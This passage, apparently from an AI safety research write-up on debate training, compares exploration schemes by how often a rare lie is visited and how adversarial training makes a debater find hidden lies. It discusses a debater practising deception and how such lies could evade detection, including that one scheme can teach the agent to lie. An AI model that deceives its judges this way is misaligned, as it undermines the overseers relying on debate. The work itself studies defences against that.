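| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 million | None |
| Random challenges in a third of debates | 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 million | More work for the judge |
| Every action has at least 5% probability | 1 in 2,000 | 266,000 | Forced mistakes by both players |
| Planted lies in 10% of debates | 1 in 1,000 | 133,000 | Alice practises deception |
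| The same, with the rare question in half of debates | 1 in 20 | 2,660 | Less practice on the common question |
| 10% of debates start after this lie | 1 in 10 | 1,330 | Can teach Alice to lie if the flaw is hidden and the mix is uneven |

Restarts need a thousandth as many debates as ordinary training here, but only because the trainer already knows which lie to start from. If the same 1,330 debates were spread over 1,000 lies, Bob would get about one visit for every ten lies, far too few unless he can apply what he learns from one lie to another. KataGo was trained with restarts from hand-made ring positions, and new attackers still found rings that it mishandled.

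An adversary can look for positions the trainer hasn't thought of. The trainer freezes Bob, trains a copy of Alice to beat him, adds her successful lies to the starting positions and trains Bob again. Each round requires a full training run for the attacker. If she finds no successful lies, Bob may be ready for every lie, or the search may have been too short.
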